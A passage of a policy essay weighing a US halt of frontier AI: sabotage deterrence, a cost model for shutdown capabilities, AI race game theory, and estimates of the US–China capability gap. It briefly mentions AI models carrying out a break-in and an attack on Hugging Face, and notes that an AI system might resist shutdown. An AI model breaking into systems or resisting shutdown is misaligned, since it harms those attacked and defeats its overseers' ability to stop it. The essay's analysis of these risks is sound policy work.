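An attacker would probably have to destroy chips or power supplies to cause a delay of years. A country could try to prevent this by burying its data centres or spreading training over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that building underground would take three to five times as long as normal and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Delaney also observes that computing is still highly concentrated. The argument that sabotage could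 work is stronger for now, though cheaper distributed training would weaken it.

The attacks that cause the longest delays are also the most likely to start a war. States regularly hack each other, but nuclear powers do not routinely bomb each other's commercial buildings. Because data centres serve both the economy and the armed forces, the victim might see an attack as broader than the attacker intended. Supporters of sabotage reply that a country can start with minor attacks and leave time to negotiate before escalating. This assumes that both governments stay calm and correctly identify who attacked them, which is difficult in a crisis.

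Delaney argues that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while racing ahead with its own, but would have more reason to negotiate if China restrained itself too. By the same logic, China might be more willing to negotiate with an America that had stopped its own projects than with one that was bombing Chinese projects to win. An American halt would then make sabotage somewhat less dangerous, though China could still treat any strike on its territory as an act of war.

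Preparing for sabotage also has drawbacks before anyone carries it out. One policy Delaney lists for people who favour MAIM is to leave American laboratories' computer security below the highest level, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing and don't resort to missiles. The same weaknesses would make it easier for China to steal American models. He thinks research on verification is worth funding whether or not one favours MAIM, since better inspections would help enforce an agreement and make either side less likely to attack a harmless project.

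## What the value of a shutdown capability depends on

People who disagree about stopping AI mostly disagree about a few quantities, and a small model can show which of them matter. Suppose the United States must decide whether to stop its most advanced AI work while China carries on. Either country's AI might cause a catastrophe that harms both. Even without a catastrophe, the United States might suffer a strategic loss. The model uses five quantities:

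- *a*: the chance that American AI causes a catastrophe if it runs on
- *b*: the chance that Chinese AI causes one
- *s*: the chance of a strategic loss if there is no catastrophe
- *L*: the cost of a catastrophe to the United States
- *D*: the cost of a strategic loss to the United States

Stopping reduces *a* to zero. It may also change the other two chances, so *b′* and *s′* stand for their values after a stop. The expected costs are:

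Cost of continuing = [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] × *L* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) × *s* × *D*

Cost of stopping = *b′* × *L* + (1 − *b′*) × *s′* × *D*

The product (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) is the chance that neither country's AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that the two dangers are independent.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A catastrophe counts as a harm of 100 and a strategic loss as a harm of 30. China's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe whatever the United States does, and stopping raises the chance of a strategic loss from 20% to 50%. The expected harm from stopping is 10 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 23.5. The expected harm from continuing depends on how dangerous American AI is.

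| Chance that American AI causes a catastrophe | Cost of continuing | Cost of stopping | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 17.1 | 23.5 | Continue |
| 10% | 23.9 | 23.5 | Stop, by a little |
| 30% | 40.8 | 23.5 | Stop |

The two choices cost the same when *a* is about 9.6%. If stopping has no effect on the danger from China's AI, it is better whenever

*a* > (*s′* − *s*) × *D* / (*L* − *s* × *D*).

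The danger from China's AI, *b*, has dropped out of the comparison, so the fact that China is also building something dangerous is not by itself a reason to continue. That danger only makes the decision matter less. If the chance of a Chinese catastrophe were 90% instead of 10%, the gap between the two options would be a ninth as large.

### Where the four positions part

People who think stopping alone hands the lead to a rival expect a large *D*, or a large difference between *s* and *s′*. If a strategic loss were as bad as a catastrophe, the United States should continue unless its own AI had more than a 37.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Someone who takes Bessent's "no day after tomorrow" literally would hold roughly this position. The displacement argument is that *b′* is greater than *b*, because China would build the system that the United States gave up. If *a* is 30%, the danger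 from China's AI would have to triple, from 10% to about 30%, for stopping to lose its advantage. If *a* is 10%, an increase of half a percentage point would be enough.

Supporters of a joint halt want to lower *b′* and *s′* by agreement. If a stop also slows China, so that *b′* is 5% and *s′* is 30%, the loss from stopping is 13.6. The loss from continuing would be 15.4 even if American AI were perfectly safe, so the effect on China alone would justify the stop.

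Chip controls and threats of sabotage such as MAIM are meant to change the same two quantities without China's consent. But the formula leaves out the risk of war. A 5% chance of a war as bad as a catastrophe would raise the expected harm from stopping from 13.6 to about 18, more than the expected harm from continuing when *a* is 2%.

The model also shows why a recall is much easier to justify than a national halt. Suppose that withdrawing one faulty AI model raises the chance of a strategic loss from 20% to only 22%. Withdrawing it is then better whenever the danger from it exceeds 0.6%. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because the formula ignores the ordinary benefits of AI, such as the hospital services a recall would interrupt.

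The assumption that a national halt removes the whole American danger is optimistic, because existing models keep running and companies may resume the same dangerous work when the halt ends. If they do, the halt will only have postponed *a*, unless someone used the time to make AI safer.

### The value of being able to stop

A government doesn't have to settle on one estimate of *a* and act on it forever. Suppose officials believe that *a* is probably 2%, but see a 5% chance that a test or an incident will warn them that it is really 30%. The average is 3.4%, well below 9.6%, so a government that had to choose now, once and for all, should continue. A government with a shutdown capability can continue now and stop if the warning comes. After a warning, stopping saves 40.8 − 23.5 = 17.3. Since the warning has a 5% chance of coming, the capability is worth 0.86 on average, before the costs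 of keeping it:

Value of holding = (chance of a warning × saving from stopping after it) − standing costs

Stopping would be a mistake 95% of the time in this example, and the capability is still worth having if it is cheap enough.

Maintaining a shutdown capability takes engineering work and reduces trust, but the largest harm could come from mistaken or abusive use. In the example, a needless national halt loses 6.4, the difference between 23.5 and 17.1. If having the capability created more than about a 13% chance of such a halt, the government would be better off without it. Stopping is still the right response to warnings as long as more than about 27% of them are real, because stopping for a false alarm loses much less than stopping for a real one saves.

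The value of holding the capability falls to zero, or below it once the standing costs are counted, in several situations:

- **No warning arrives in time.** Anthropic discovered its models' first break-in only months later, when a switch could no longer have prevented it.
- **The switch fails.** A system that can resist shutdown may also be one of the most dangerous.
- **Stopping is worse even after a warning.** Someone who thinks a strategic loss is as bad as a catastrophe would not order a national halt at 30%, since their threshold is 37.5%. They might still want a recall power.
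- **Nobody would use it.** Officials might see the warning and decide that stopping costs too much.
- **Others would stop anyway.** If companies stopped dangerous systems themselves nine times out of ten, a legal power would add only a tenth of the saving.

### Races in which both sides cut corners

The cost model takes China's behaviour as given, but China may react to what the United States does. Game theorists have tried to model this by having each side choose its best response to the other.

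*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its skill minus its care, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI works safely. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, none if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

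If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, each settles on a level of care equal to *m*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *m* is the highest possible skill, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With *m* and *e* both at 1, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger. If two teams at full enmity know each other's skill, their chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a close second place pushes the leader to take risks.

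The finding about knowledge matters for inspections, which would show each side the other's progress, but it depends on the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states might also discover that they are far apart and relax. In their model, both sides knowing each other's capabilities is safer than each knowing only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

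In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, no team can stop building. Even a team that takes every precaution finishes its AI and may win with it. The model can therefore help explain how rivalry might make both *a* and *b* larger than they need to be, but not what would be lost by halting.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes two states that gradually learn how a risky technology works. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster is always worse than losing. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe.

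One result is that a trailing state waits to deploy its AI if it is far behind or doesn't much mind losing. If it hates losing and its technology is good enough to have a chance, it gambles on deploying early. A state in this second position becomes more careful when it catches up, because it can get the same performance from technology it understands better. An American halt that let China draw level might therefore make China's AI less dangerous, putting *b′* below *b*. The opposite could also happen, since a state too far behind to compete becomes more dangerous as it starts to catch up.

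The other result is that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely, because states then dare to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. This is awkward for supporters of a switch. In one example with low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if the chance of disaster on each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds off. Above 20%, the leader holds off too.

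Stafford and colleagues don't discuss shutdown switches, but officials who trusted a switch might allow riskier systems in the same way. In the cost model, the whole benefit of 0.86 would disappear if having the switch led companies to take risks that raised *a* from 2% to just over 3% when no warning came. Thierer's worry about false assurance is therefore more serious than it may look.

Their model also omits two ways a state might use a shutdown capability. A state can delay deployment but can't halt research, because both states learn at a fixed rate. Nor can it withdraw a system that has started to go wrong, because the race ends with the first success or disaster.

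### The "suicide region"

The option to delay an irreversible decision is normally worth more when mistakes do more damage. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher Tan (2025) argues that a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all human cognitive work, destroys this value. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a popular version of the argument, in which "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

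Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deploying an AGI costs 10 and has a 50% chance of going well. If it goes well, the deploying state wins a prize worth 60 and its rival gets nothing. If it goes badly, both lose 100. A state that deploys expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, while a state that waits as its rival deploys expects −50. Deploying is therefore 20 better than waiting, even though the state expects to lose heavily by doing it.

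If the disaster were ten times worse, deploying would give −480 and waiting would give −500, so the difference would still be 20. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice, because both states suffer it whoever deploys. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. It runs from 20 to 120 with the original disaster and from 20 to 1,020 with the larger one.

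The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. This is the purest form of the displacement argument, in which an American stop does not change the total chance of a catastrophe. Under this assumption, with *a* at 30% in the cost model, *b′* would be 37%, and stopping would cost 46.5, compared with 40.8 for continuing. Stopping would still cost more at any higher value of *L*.

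Waiting has value if China would deploy later, more carefully or not at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly answers the claim that most of the danger will arise whatever one country does. It argues that no country is guaranteed to race, and that one country's racing may cause its opponent to start.

Tan accepts part of this. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could weigh the danger without worrying about being beaten. A large lead would therefore restore much of the value of a shutdown capability. But Tan also warns that near the end of the race, a state that learns its rival is about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

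Tan also argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race, because it would only persuade both sides that a full disaster was worse than they had thought. This seems too pessimistic, even under Tan's own formulas. A warning is at least as likely to change beliefs about how probable a disaster is, and that probability doesn't cancel out of the formulas, because a state wins the prize only if its AGI works. If the chance of success in the example fell from 50% to 25%, the smallest prize worth racing for would double from 20 to 40.

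A warning could still backfire if each side trusted its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its AGI has a 60% chance of going well and its rival's only 50%. If a disaster would be a loss of 100, being first has an extra benefit of 10, because it stops the less careful rival from getting there first. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with the severity of the disaster, so the people who fear AI most may have the strongest reason to race.

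Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. A state or company that deployed without a safety certificate could forfeit a large deposit, or the winner could promise the loser a share of the prize. With an equal split, nobody would gain by going first. In the cost model, sharing the prize would reduce *D*.

Tan's game ends as soon as somebody deploys, so it doesn't include a power to recall a system after deployment. Tan also assumes that the winner takes almost everything. The argument is a good reason to doubt that fear alone will stop a close race to a decisive technology.

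### When a state would stop alone

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers and admit it is very uncertain. The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which both states are fairly confident about who is ahead. A value of 1 means a catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good.

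| State's chance of winning if both make the same choice | How bad a catastrophe must be if the rival pauses too | How bad it must be if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | Any cost is enough | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 3.7 | 16.8 |

A state with a comfortable lead might stop alone if it feared a catastrophe about as much as it wanted to win. An evenly matched state would need to fear a catastrophe almost nine times as much as it wanted to win, but less than twice as much if its rival paused too. A large lead and an agreement with the rival therefore have a similar effect, since either one reduces how much a state must fear a catastrophe before it will stop.

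The thresholds for stopping alone are probably too low, because a "pause" in this model is closer to very careful development than to a halt. Under the table's assumptions, an evenly matched state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance of coming first. A state that halted development would give up that chance for as long as the halt lasted.

Both sides also choose only once, whereas a real government can stop for a few months and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and a disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of that research. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

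The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. With the profit and safety figures in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, constant racing is the only stable pattern they find when their measure of danger is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced. Above 1, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. The safe interval is worth more to the leader than the part of the lead it gives up.

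This is the best support among these models for a short stop by one side. But AI systems already too advanced for current safety methods remain dangerous during a pause, so *a* falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. Restraint also becomes harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research continues at the same speed whatever the companies do. A halt would achieve less if researchers need the newest models to make progress, as opponents of a pause argued in 2023, but it might achieve more if researchers mostly need time and staff.

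### What the models leave to evidence

The increase from *s* to *s′* depends on the size of the American lead and on how quickly China would advance without newer American models to learn from.

Whether *b′* is higher or lower than *b* depends on why China is building. Past arms races offer some evidence about how rivals respond when one side holds back.

The value of a shutdown capability also depends on whether officials are willing to use it. The calculation assumed that they would do so whenever a real warning made stopping worthwhile. But by then a company could stand to lose billions of dollars in sales, and the government could be afraid of losing its lead. Past decisions about whether to stop under similar pressure are therefore a better guide than the calculation.

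## Whether a rival would overtake a country that stopped

Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China. Qian quotes this warning in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and adds that nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear idea of how large a lead would be enough.

### How far behind Chinese models are

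The research group Epoch AI tracks how far Chinese models trail American ones, using an index that combines each model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, and was four months at its smallest.

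Later estimates are similar, although they compare different models on different tests. NDTV reports one from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports another, which Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, based on METR's data about the length of tasks models can complete. Chris McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a joint American and British government assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives a newer figure from Epoch.

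| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models on many tests | 7 on average |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with the best closed models | 4 to 7 (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on length of task | 4.4 |
| US and UK governments, 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models on cyber skills | About 6 |
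| Epoch, late 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

AISI and Mozilla measured open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the result is a reasonable substitute for comparing countries. Mozilla also calculated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in under a year. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its data end on 1 September. Since then, American companies have released stronger models and made their models harder to copy, and the US government has restricted access to rented chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could grow to nine months.

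*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, distinguishes these backward-looking estimates from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A government planning a stop would want the forward-looking figure. It could be longer than seven months because Chinese companies have fewer chips than the American companies that reached that level first, or shorter because copying is easier than inventing.

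Epoch also dates models by their public release, which understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, for example, would never have appeared in a public index. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds two months to the lead for this reason, making it about nine months, though the two months are the writer's own guess.

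### Why some people think the gap is only 2.7%

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited the figure as a reason for American anxiety.

The 2.7% figure probably comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score. But that percentage depends on the scale's zero point, which is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same two models would be 8% apart. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

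The gap differs on other scales. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6%, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best American model recently scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, which makes the American score 38% higher. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. The scales also measure different skills. Chinese models have sometimes topped public rankings since early 2025, but an American model has held first place on Epoch's index since 2023.

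### What the difference in computing power predicts

The American advantage in compute is much larger than a few months' lead might suggest. A chart in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) shows the United States with 77% of the world's AI compute and China with 12%, a ratio of about six to one. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share at 74%.

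The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the ratio between the leading companies is about 16 to one, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. This ratio seems more relevant than the national shares, because only a few companies in each country train frontier models and national totals include chips used for other work.

IFP estimated how much China gains from distillation. ChinaTalk and *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, both describe the result. IFP looked at how AI capabilities have risen with compute and concluded that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the limited evidence on distillation, including experiments by DeepSeek, to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. This leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch and others observe.

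80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. The figures are consistent if each doubling of compute is worth about 3¼ months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, or 13 months, and a fourfold gain is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The result is sensitive to the first step. With RAND's national shares, the advantage is only about 2.7 doublings, so compute alone would imply a lead of just under nine months, and distillation would need to account for only about two months. The good match with the observed gap therefore gives limited support to IFP's estimate. Other advantages and disadvantages of Chinese companies, such as better engineering or worse data, could also explain part of the difference.

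### How much Chinese companies learn from American ones

Distillation saves the most on reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts problems and learns from its successes. American companies now spend more than half their compute on such methods, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that copies the results can skip much of the trial and error.

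DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation works, but training a small model on the output of its own company's best model is easier than training a Chinese frontier model on the output of a foreign competitor that is trying to prevent it. Chinese companies are nonetheless attempting this on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

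ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. Besides distilling models, a follower can adopt methods that the leader has shown to work, learn new techniques from published research or gossip, and buy training data months later for much less money. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington makes a similar estimate for distillation alone. He thinks the gap, which Hindustan Times puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

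Others think these estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on a frontier model's outputs gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that this is the main cause of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent". In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert called the effect of three distillation campaigns reported by Anthropic very mixed, partly because outsiders cannot know how much else the companies collected.

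New defences may help settle the argument. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are collecting outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these defences have cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already get around them by offering access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. Hiding the reasoning also protects coding models less well, because customers can still see the code and the model's actions, and can test whether the code works.

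If Chinese progress slows sharply over the next year, that will be some evidence that distillation mattered. But the new limits on rented chips arrived at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused the slowdown.

### Two ways of slowing down without stopping

ChinaTalk uses these estimates to examine two policies. In the first, the government restricts what American companies put into their research, for instance by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk concludes that this would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much compute, so companies that gave up half their chips would lose much less than half their progress.

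A rough calculation from IFP's figures suggests that if American companies gave up half their compute, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold and their expected lead would shrink by 3.25 months. If distillation was still worth 6.5 months to China, the remaining lead would be 3.25 months, or zero if the companies gave up three-quarters of their compute. But with less progress to copy, distillation might recover only half of the smaller lead, the same share as now. Companies that gave up three-quarters of their compute would then still be 3.25 months ahead. The first policy therefore looks safe for moderate cuts and uncertain for deep ones.

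Under the second policy, companies continue training but test new models for longer before releasing them. Suppose Chinese companies gain six months by learning from released American models, and American companies delay every release by an extra six months. The Chinese companies then lose six months' worth of new models to learn from, so they slow down too. ChinaTalk expects the true gap, which includes unreleased models, to stay the same or grow.

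The gap visible to the public might change differently. If the true lead is nine months and American companies already hold models back for two months, their best public models are seven months ahead. An extra six months of delay would cut this to one month until the Chinese companies slowed down. Chinese models might then seem to have caught up, and politicians who already worry about China would probably want to end the delay.

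Neither delaying releases nor restricting compute is a complete halt. ChinaTalk says that delaying releases doesn't slow the growth of capabilities. It would also do little about accidents inside the companies, such as the July attack. Restricting compute lets American companies keep advancing, so a Chinese company would have to advance faster to overtake them, whereas in a halt it would only have to continue. Milder safety rules sacrifice even less than either policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' current demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%.

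### How long a complete halt could last

For a complete halt, a simple formula gives the lead that remains when training resumes:

Lead left = starting lead − (length of the stop × *r*)

Here *r* is China's rate of progress as a share of its normal rate. It is 1 if China carries on as before and 0.5 if the loss of new American models halves its progress. The table gives the remaining lead in months, and a minus sign means China is ahead.

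| Starting lead | 6-month stop, *r* = 1 | 6-month stop, *r* = 0.5 | 12-month stop, *r* = 1 | 12-month stop, *r* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | −2 | 1 | −8 | −2 |
| 7 months | 1 | 4 | −5 | 1 |
| 9 months | 3 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

With a 7-month lead, the United States could stop for six months and stay ahead even if China didn't slow down at all. Whether it could stop for a year and stay ahead depends on how much China slowed down. Recalling one model for three weeks would shorten the lead by less than a month, even if China continued at full speed.

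Nobody has measured *r*, because no leading country has ever halted. IFP's estimate suggests *r* is about 0.5, if Chinese companies working alone would need 13 months to cover the distance that now takes them 6.5. But drafting would continue for a while after a halt in training, because American models would stay on sale and Chinese companies could keep learning from them until they had nearly caught up. Suppose *r* is 1 for the first four months and 0.5 afterwards. If the United States stopped for 12 months with a 7-month lead, China would end up a month ahead, whereas it would still be a month behind if *r* were 0.5 throughout.

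Blocking distillation before a halt should lengthen the American lead, perhaps to 13 months, but Chinese companies would by then be progressing on their own, so the halt would hardly slow them. A 12-month halt leaves a one-month lead whether the country starts with a 13-month lead and *r* at 1 or a 7-month lead and *r* at 0.5. A 6-month halt leaves seven months in the first case and four in the second. If the halt lasts more than a year, the country does better with the shorter lead and the more dependent rival.

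The formula also assumes that American companies could restart at full speed. They probably could after a pause of a few weeks, but after a year some of the staff may have left and the chips may be in use for other work, so the real loss would be larger than the table shows.

### Whether China could go on alone

Chinese companies could probably keep advancing if the leading country stopped, because they have chips, skilled researchers and inventions of their own. DeepSeek, for example, developed a widely admired way to make models more efficient. Hindustan Times compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. A cyclist drafting behind another rider is probably a closer comparison, because the cyclist can keep pedalling when the leader stops, while a water-skier would sink.

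Some Chinese executives worry about their dependence on American models. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told its AI staff not to distil other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to pull ahead. The company's fear of the White House may also have influenced him. Chinese companies also rely on American ones for direction. A source quoted in the same article said DeepSeek might be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had never appeared.

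The opposite risk is that drafting frees up money for independent research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a company that gets ideas from the leaders saves on research and could spend the savings on new ideas or more compute. But Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to invent better methods faster, since they can run fewer experiments.

Qian doubts that China's other advantages would make up for this. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power is of little use for AI without chips. Talented researchers from China who work in America mostly stay there. Of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

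This evidence is reassuring about a slowdown but less so about a complete halt. Chinese companies wouldn't need to invent faster than American ones if the American ones had stopped. Researchers might also leave a country where they could no longer train frontier models. Chinese-origin researchers make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States, so *r* could rise even if only a modest share of them returned to China.

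### Theft and extra chips

The lead could also suddenly disappear if spies stole the weights of the best American model. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, expects China to try. The project's *Why America Wins* discusses a scenario in which China steals both research secrets and finished models but never fully closes the gap.

A stolen model is normally out of date within months because the Americans keep building. During a halt, it would remain the best in the world until the thief improved it. If China stole the leading model on the first day of a six-month halt, the American lead would start close to zero, and China would finish three to six months ahead. Security therefore matters more during a halt than during a race.

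More chips would have a slower effect. On IFP's figures, doubling Chinese compute would eventually bring China about 3¼ months closer. China can hardly double its compute soon with its own factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started producing a type of memory chip that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of those it makes work, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

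China's compute supply depends heavily on what it can buy, rent or smuggle. IFP estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of the total and smuggled chips another fifth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled share at about a third, with a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the size of China's compute stock is very uncertain.

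American export controls could reduce these supplies during a halt. By IFP's figures, losing all its rented compute would set China back by a little over a month. The new rules already seem to be hurting Chinese developers. Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow down, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases. However, large companies have stockpiles, and some may find other places to rent compute.

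A halt could also make export controls harder to keep. At present, American customers will buy almost any chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China. If the United States banned the largest training runs at home, demand might fall, and chip makers would have a stronger reason to lobby for permission to sell to China. The government would have to resist that lobbying while also asking the industry to accept a halt.

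### When AI speeds up AI research

The arithmetic gives every month equal weight, but later months may matter more as AI systems take over AI research. ChinaTalk notes that most of this research is software work, so a model that can program on its own can help build its successor.

Using AI to speed up AI development favours the leader at first. If American companies used AI to work at twice the normal speed for seven months, they would make 14 months of ordinary progress. A follower without equally good tools would need 14 months to catch up, so the United States could stop for longer than its seven-month lead suggests.

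The advantage shrinks once the follower has similar tools. Chinese researchers may not have to build them if they can use American models through resellers while American companies are forbidden to train new ones. In the formula, *r* would then rise above 1. Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and stops for six months. If China moves at normal speed for the first three months and at double speed for the rest, it makes nine months of progress and ends two months ahead. At a steady *r* of 1, it would end one month behind. At double speed from the start, it would catch up in three and a half months.

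## Whether the United States and China are in an arms race over AI

How fast China would develop AI during an American halt depends partly on why it is building AI. In a true arms race, a halt might reduce some of the pressure on Chinese laboratories, yet American officials tend to describe an arms race while predicting that China would ignore a halt.

### What would count as evidence

In an arms race, each side increases its effort because the other did. Fast progress in both the United States and China doesn't show that this is happening. Companies everywhere may have adopted large AI models because they found that the method worked, just as farmers in two countries may buy tractors in the same decade because tractors work, whatever the other country's farmers do.

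Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, put this idea into equations before the Second World War. A stripped-down version looks like this:

Chinese effort = effort China would make anyway + (*k* × American effort)

Here *k* measures how strongly China responds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American effort is 100 and Chinese effort is 60, in some unit that combines money, chips and staff.

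| Effort China would make anyway | *k* | Chinese effort now | If American effort halves | If American effort stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.1 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 35 | 10 |

The two rows look the same today, so the size of China's present effort cannot show which one is right. Only a change on one side, followed by a change on the other, can reveal *k*.

A similar equation describes American effort, and in an arms race *k* is well above zero in both. If *k* is high only in the American equation, the United States is reacting to China's effort, but China isn't reacting to American effort. China's *k* could even be negative, if a trailing country works harder when the leader pauses because it sees a chance to overtake.

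The United States and China have so far responded to each other most clearly over chips. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes how the United States kept tightening its export controls after October 2022. By May 2025, China had retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and Huawei was trying to rebuild the whole Chinese chip supply chain.

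The exchange over chips is good evidence of a trade conflict but weaker evidence of an arms race. China was responding to an attempt to cut off its supplies, and might have cared much less if American laboratories had simply grown. We therefore can't infer much from the exchange about how China would respond if an American company trained a larger model.

### What the two governments say they want

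American leaders clearly see AI as a race with China. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Hegseth has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins", and Vice President JD Vance fears that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI, according to Lawfare. Democrats use similar language. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI.

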